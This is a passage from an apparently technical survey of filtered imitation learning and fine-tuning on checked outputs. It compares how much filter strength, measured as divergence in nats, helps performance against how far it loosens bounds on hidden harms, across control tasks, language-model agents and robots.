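| Task | All data | Top 40% | Top 25% | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4.3 | 41.1 | 40.9 | 40.8 |
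| Reacher | 5.4 | 10.7 | 16.2 | 33.1 |

For HalfCheetah, the mildest filter, which keeps the top 40% of demonstrations, achieves the whole gain at a nominal divergence of 0.916 nats. Tightening it to 10% raises the divergence to 2.303 nats and the limit on how much hidden harms can grow from 2.5 to 10 times, without improving performance. For Reacher, each tighter filter improves performance. The only way to find out which case applies is to run the learners in the environment, which is why *Decision Transformer* calls the method unrealistic in practice. Those runs could also cause the accidents a team is trying to avoid.

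The percentages there are shares of time steps, not episodes. If the best episodes last twice as long as average, the top 10% of time steps come from 5% of the episodes, so the divergence measured over whole episodes is 2.996 nats.

Light and colleagues tested the same percentages on recordings of fully trained agents and found no consistent gain from filtering. Keeping 40% worked best in the games Bigfish and Starpilot, while keeping 100% worked best in Jumper. All the learners scored far below the agents they copied, with 1.0 points against 14.3 in Bigfish, for example. The learners had about 7,000 adjustable parameters and the original agents about 620,000, so here too the learners' ability to copy was probably what limited their scores.

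Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that a filter throws away most of the data when good recordings are rare. They keep all the recordings and give high-scoring ones more weight. Together with a second change to the training, this raised the average score of two existing methods by 8% and 18%. Like exponential reweighting, this weighting lacks the filter's fixed limit on the density ratio.

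### Language models

Developers often fine-tune a language model on outputs that have passed a check. If the outputs are the model's own, P is the model before fine-tuning. In many recent studies the outputs come from a stronger model. In that case log(1/q) is a distance from that stronger model, and the student may move much further from its own starting point.

In *Marathoner* (2026), the model Kimi K3 attempted 53,000 tasks in each of three software environments, and 40,820 of the 159,000 attempts succeeded. Keeping these 25.7% gives a divergence of 1.36 nats from Kimi K3, but the model trained on them was the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. *ClawTrack* (2026) kept a similar share, the best 5,000 of about 20,000 attempts by stronger models, ranked by how well each step was carried out. It trained the same students either on these or on 5,000 random attempts with correct outcomes. A 14-billion-parameter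 student scored 0.285 on average without training, 0.326 with the random attempts and 0.410 with the best ones. A 30-billion-parameter student scored 0.439, 0.479 and 0.637. Both training sets were the same size, so the extra gain comes from the selection.

Milder filters had smaller effects. *Cowork-Gym* (2026) kept 70% of its attempts (0.357 nats) using two rules that take the student into account. It applied them separately within ten groups of similar length, so the mix of lengths stayed the same. One rule improved scores for all nine combinations of student and benchmark, some only slightly, while the other lowered scores for two.

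*Filter, Then Reweight* (2026) filtered a student model's own attempts at mathematics problems, discarding those that a teacher model found least probable. Average accuracy was 58.5% with 10% discarded, 60.8% with 20%, 58.8% with 30% and 58.1% with 40%. The corresponding divergences run from 0.105 to 0.511 nats. The formula of Kulkarni and colleagues predicts a peak in the middle, but the differences here are about two points. *AdaRubric* (2026) also got its best result in the middle, when it kept 61.5% of the data, but it used a different filtering rule for each share kept, and the model learned from preferences between pairs of attempts instead of copying.

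*Never Stop Thinking* (2026) filters a model's own attempts by outcome. In an earlier training stage, 39% of the attempts used were wrong. A filter that removed exactly those would give a divergence of log(1/0.61), or 0.494 nats. After one round of training on checked attempts, the better of two versions raised success in turn-based conversations from 51.5% (95% interval 44 to 58) to 71.0% (64 to 77), with almost no change in streaming conversations. The second round's effects were within the noise.

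*What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) found a similar plateau in a robot that made 20 attempts in each of 20 rounds and retrained on its accumulated successes and the original expert demonstrations. Its success rate rose at first and then levelled off. The divergence from filtering shrinks as the robot improves, because keeping only the successes adds 0.693 nats when half of the attempts succeed and 0.105 when nine in ten do. Early rounds are more likely to produce no successes. At a success rate of 10%, all 20 attempts in a round fail 12% of the time.

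### Measurements of harm and divergence

Nearly all of these results are success rates or task scores. The exception is Carey, who also plotted the hidden loss, including the penalty for trapping the ball. He did not measure any learner's KL divergence from the players, so the divergences he reports in nats are nominal values calculated from q.

Zhou and colleagues recorded violent crashes of the robot arm, though not to test filtering. They trained each method on four tasks, with four ways of representing the robot's state and actions. Reinforcement-learning methods produced crashes in 6 of 48 combinations of method, task and representation, while imitating all the data produced crashes in none of 16. This agrees with Carey's finding that imitation is safer than optimisation, but it can't show whether a stricter filter makes crashes more common.

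For language models, the missing measurement would take fairly little compute. A developer can draw outputs from the fine-tuned model, compute each output's log probability under that model and under the original, and average the difference. This average estimates the learner's own divergence, including the errors it made in copying.
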